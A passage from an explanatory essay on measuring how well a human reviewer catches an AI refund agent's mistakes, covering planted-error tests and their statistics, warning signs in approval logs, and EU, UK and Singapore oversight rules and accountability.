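With only 20 cases, the result is compatible with the employee missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to half of them. If the firm then redesigns the request and she catches 17 of 20, the redesign may have made no difference. If her true catch rate were about 78% under both designs, a gap at least that large between the two results, in either direction, would still appear about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 70% to 85%, the firm would need about 120 planted errors under each design. At one a week, the comparison would take more than four years.

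A small test can still settle a decision when the threshold is far from the result. Under the *p* × *q* × *L* rule, ignoring correct refunds she refuses, asking about a £600 refund is worthwhile if she catches more than about 8% of errors. Even the bottom of the interval, 48%, is well above that, so the firm should keep that gate. For a £60 refund, the threshold is about 76%, which is inside the interval, so 20 cases are too few to decide. A small test can also reveal a very bad arrangement. If she catches two of ten errors, her true rate is unlikely to be much above 50%.

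Splitting 20 planted errors evenly among four classes leaves five in each, and catching all five is still compatible with a true catch rate of 57%. A small firm should probably plant most of its errors where a miss would do the most harm, such as in emails that disclose personal details.

### Why the result may be too optimistic

People may look harder when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted errors to overstate how often people catch real ones. Planting many errors at once has a similar effect, because an employee who has just found two will look for a third.

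The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that such alertness fades quickly. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came between them, participants fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and overall, participants who had seen a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't. Still, a firm that plants its errors in clusters may be measuring only a short burst of attention.

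Learning their results may help people for longer. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the rise, since every group got the feedback. If feedback does help, the tests also train people, but the measured rate then applies to a workforce that is tested regularly.

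The choice of errors matters at least as much. In the same experiment, the share of errors fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a manager could produce almost any catch rate by choosing easy or hard cases. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise much of the research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and planted errors can be artificial too. The firm should compare them with the real mistakes it discovers later. If customers mostly report refunds sent to the wrong person but most of the planted errors are wrong amounts, the catch rate is a poor guide to the firm's actual losses.

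A test result also applies only to the agent the firm tested. A new model may make different kinds of errors, so the firm should repeat at least part of the test after an update.

### Warning signs in the logs

The firm can also look for signs of weak oversight in its ordinary logs, which takes less work than planting errors. Suppose the employee approved 97% of requests in March, with a median review time of 60 seconds. In June, she again approved 97%, but her median time fell to 15 seconds. If the requests didn't get shorter or simpler, she may have stopped checking them. Other signs include approvals in rapid bursts at the end of the day, links to evidence that she never opens, and mistakes that customers find before she does.

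None of these proves carelessness, since a practised employee also works faster, but the firm can use them to decide when to run a test. Similarly, the ICO wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

Dissanayake and colleagues' results give little reason to collect more data about the employee herself. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their pulse with a watch, and neither reliably showed who would find a defect. Keyboard activity could even mislead a manager. Participants spent 62% of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed a silent defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. Software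 that treats a pause in typing as idleness would penalise more careful reviewers. Time spent on the task was more informative, at 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed, although some of the difference may be the time it took to make the repair.

People may also try to raise any score without improving the oversight. An employee with a bonus for catching planted errors can refuse everything doubtful, or learn to spot the tests because test customers always have new accounts. A manager whose own bonus depends on the result can choose obvious errors. The firm should therefore report wrong refusals next to errors caught, vary the cases, and have someone with no stake in the result choose them. It should tell staff that tests take place and use the results to judge the arrangement, not to rank individuals. If two employees get 20 cases each, the difference between catching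 14 errors and 17 could easily be luck, so the firm shouldn't discipline anyone over it.

### What the rules require

The EU, the UK and Singapore all expect human oversight to be more than nominal, but none of the texts discussed here sets a minimum share of errors that it must catch.

| | Legal force | What it asks of human oversight | Testing the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, for high-risk systems | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | No specific test |
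| UK data-protection rules | Binding, for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people | A person must be meaningfully involved, or the decision counts as solely automated | The ICO suggests testing samples and mystery shopping |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | People approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions | Regular audits of human oversight |

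Article 14 applies to uses such as screening job applicants, but probably not to the bicycle firm's agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a customer-service agent that issues refunds as high-risk only if it feeds into credit, insurance or similar decisions. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act doesn't define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. Article 14 may not suit agents, though. It says that overseers should be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They can simply ignore a recommendation, but an agent's output may be a payment that has already gone out.

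*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's article on human oversight naively assumes that people can follow what an agent does in real time, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. It adds that an automatic shutdown needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state. It also considers the duties on deployers, the organisations that use the system, surprisingly thin. Deployers must assign competent people with training and authority, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but on the paper's reading, the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

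The first criticism is strongest for actions that are both fast and irreversible. For many other actions, a provider can make reversal feasible by building in a delay or a saved copy, and Article 14 arguably gives it a reason to do so. The gap in deployers' duties seems more serious, because the deployer decides how many requests each employee gets and how much time the employee has to handle them. More detailed rules may come from the European standard on human oversight, which Nannini and colleagues report that standards bodies were still drafting and planned to complete in late 2026. They also report that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

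*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator ICO, describes a manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of job applicants whom software has marked red. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager approved them. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment. A £60 refund is unlikely to have effects serious enough for the rules on solely automated decisions to apply.

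Singapore's framework for AI agents, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks organisations to require human approval for steps such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Organisations could use planted errors to carry out these audits. An updated version of the framework appeared on 20 May 2026, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*.

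An international meeting of AI scientists, held in Singapore the same month, led to ten principles for managing agents. The one on human oversight matches people's involvement to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would relax approval as an agent proves reliable. The firm can calculate how much evidence of reliability it needs. Suppose a disclosed address costs £2,000, the employee catches three in four errors and each approval request costs 50p. Requests then cost more than they save only when fewer than one email in 3,000 is wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would need about 9,000 emails in a row without an error, or nine months' worth. The firm can therefore relax approval of irreversible actions only slowly, and may have to start the count again with a new model.

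### Who is responsible for a missed error

Suppose the employee in the two o'clock case had approved the deletion based on the original request, which showed two account numbers and the word "duplicate". The log would list her as the approver. Critics call someone in this position a "liability sponge" because she takes the blame for a system that others designed. Blaming her wouldn't protect the next customer, since whoever replaced her would see the same uninformative request.

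Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in a 2022 article on government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do the checking that such policies expect of them, so the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed requiring institutions to show evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, say that responsibility for overseeing agents now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools to do it well.

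Naming an approver does, however, give somebody the authority to refuse. Without a named approver, an employee who doubts a £9,000 payment may not know whether she is allowed to stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which human operators caught errors by automated systems, though it also describes the evidence on ways to improve human oversight as inconsistent.

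The reply holds only if reviewers have real authority. The ICO wrote in 2019 that they need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. At the bicycle firm, that means the employee has the facts and enough time, and nobody marks her down for slowing the queue. Under Singapore's framework, both the organisation and its people remain accountable for what an agent does, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

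After an employee misses an error in a request, the firm can show the same request to several of her colleagues, under the same time pressure and among the same number of harmless requests. If most of them approve it too, the owner should change the request or the workload. If nearly all of them refuse it, he has a reason to talk to the employee, though she may have had a bad day. To make this test possible, the log should record her name, what the request showed, how many others she handled that day, and who decided that one person could check them all.
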